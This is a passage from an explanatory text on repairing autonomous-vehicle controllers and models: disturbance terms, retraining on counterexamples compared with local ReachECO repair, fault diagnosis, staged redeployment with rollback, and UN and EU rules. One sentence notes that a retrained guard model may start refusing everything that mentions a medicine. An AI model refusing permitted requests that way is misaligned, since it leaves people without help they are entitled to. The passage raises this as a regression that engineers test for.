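One way to repair a refuted model is to add a disturbance. Suppose the model assumes that the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s², but tests show that the true figure can be off by 1 m/s² either way. The update adds an unknown term to the equation of motion, calculates the controller's stopping distance from 5 m/s², and changes the steps of the proof to match. At 20 m/s, the required distance rises from 33 to 40 m. If only the equation changed, the controller would still use the old distance.

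Other updates replace a symbol with a measured value, replace a worst-case bound with a closer approximation, or change a stationary obstacle to a moving one. The most ambitious update learns simple equations of motion from data and derives a controller and a proof.

Fulton and Platzer mostly apply updates at design time, because recomputing models and proofs takes too long on the road. Engineers can use the updates to produce many candidate models for model update learning, which makes it more likely that one is accurate. The new model still needs a monitor, because the disturbance may exceed 1 m/s².

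### Retraining on counterexamples

Sometimes the model of the world is fine but the network breaks the rule. The usual repair is to add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, retrain, and verify again. This loop is not guaranteed to end, because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere and cause new failures. The second network in the highway study was trained on more dangerous situations than the first but still failed verification.

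*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with a local repair method, ReachECO. The controllers divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell, so a repair can change one cell without changing the others.

ReachECO follows every state that the car could reach. If any of these might lead to a crash, it searches for a different action at that step. If no action helps, it goes back a step and tries again, since the action that causes a crash may come several seconds before it. After each repair, it verifies the controller again from the first step that the change affects.

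The table gives average results for a simulated cruise control. "Crash states known" means that the researchers gave the method the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable.

| Repair | Crash states known | Verified | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining ordinary ReLU networks | Yes | Yes | 29 min | 47.8% |
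| ReachECO | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining ReLU networks with a safety reward | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Retraining on counterexamples worked here, so it can be useful even without a guarantee. But it changed almost the whole controller to fix a limited fault, even though the training data included safe examples of the old behaviour. Each change could break something that nobody thought to verify. The task was also very easy, with a state of only two numbers and a car in front that never changed speed.

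Local repairs can also conflict. One failure may require braking in a cell where another requires a different action. ReachECO uses a solver to look for a set of actions that satisfies every repair. If there is none, it tries to intervene earlier, and if that also fails, it returns "unknown".

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also supports local repair. When new obstacles appeared one after another, retraining the whole network often became infeasible, while local repair restored safety for every obstacle within the time limit. Choosing too small a region to repair could make the repair impossible, but too large a region made it slow.

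Engineers usually have to rely on tests for networks that classify images. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes an attempt to correct a network that classifies car images while keeping all its correct answers. The researchers tried 66 settings, ran each ten times, and found one that worked. Anyone who picks the best of 660 runs should test it on new images, because its result may be partly due to luck.

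A repaired model may satisfy the rule it used to break but break a different one. A car that learns to leave more room may start to brake harder than its comfort rule allows. A guard model retrained on harmful questions about medicines that it had missed may start to refuse everything that mentions a medicine. Engineers therefore need to check the repaired model against all the rules and include harmless cases that resemble the counterexamples.

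### Finding out what was at fault

An alarm shows that something doesn't fit, but the repair depends on what doesn't fit. Engineers can usually narrow this down with the recorded data and a few tests.

| At fault | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The action was reasonable, or no controller could have obeyed | Rewrite the rule and recheck the whole set |
| Network | The inputs were correct, but replaying them gives a forbidden output | Patch or retrain, then verify |
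| Sensor | A separate instrument disagrees with the reading | Recalibrate or replace it, or allow for a larger error |
| Environment | The sensors agree and the command was permitted, but the car moved differently | Change the model and prove it again |

The last row can cover different causes. Wet roads and worn brake pads may both reduce braking to 4 m/s², but the road will dry, while the pads will only get worse. A braking test on a dry track can distinguish the two. The car needs a model for rain if the wet road was the cause, and new brake pads if they are worn.

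There may also be more than one fault. After the Cruise crash, correcting only the map would have left in place software that could misjudge the next impact.

### Returning to service

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven stages for replacing a learned component. Engineers register the new version, check its compatibility with the rest of the system, and test it in isolation. They then run it alongside the old version on the same live inputs, without letting it control the system. If it does well, they activate it, monitor it, and keep the old version ready for a rollback. One compatibility check tests whether the fallback still works with the new version. This check is easy to forget when the new version performs better.

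They tried this on a simulated robot arm, with faults they had put into some of the new versions themselves. The first checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. Later stages are meant to catch the rest, and 40 per cent of the regressions found in testing appeared only in the parallel run.

When the researchers skipped all the stages and activated every version at once, the unsafe activation rate reached 60 per cent by the final round, compared with zero with the stages. The robot completed 67.4 per cent of its tasks with the stages and 72.9 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

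In another test, the process caught every faulty version but seems to have rejected more than half of the good ones. The paper labels this rejection rate the "false accept rate", which can't be right if no faulty version got through. A process that strict may delay repairs that people need.

Parallel running suits guard models particularly well, because a guard only labels text. If the old and new guards label the same 100,000 messages and disagree on 400, reviewers need to read only those 400 to compare the two. If the new guard is right on 300 of them and the old one on 100, the new one makes 200 fewer mistakes. The comparison doesn't reveal messages that both guards label wrongly.

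Running the new controller in parallel with the old one works less well for a car. If the new controller would have braked at 60 m and the old one didn't, the car enters situations it would never have reached under the new controller. The parallel run tests single decisions, and only a simulator, a test track or a cautious trial can test their consequences.

A rollback restores the version that observation refuted, so it should also restore the restrictions that applied while the engineers worked on the repair. If the repaired braking model turns out to be faulty, the car should go back to the old software with restrictions such as a lower speed or a 65 m gap, rather than assume again that it can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, about a fifth of rollbacks did not restore a safe working state, so the system also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the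 rollback.

The rules for changing software in service cover part of this. UN Regulation No. 156 requires that, if an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle can restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This doesn't help when an update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance. A braking bound that software may tighten only within a proved range could fit that exemption fairly easily. Retraining that alters nearly all of a controller's behaviour seems less likely to fit.
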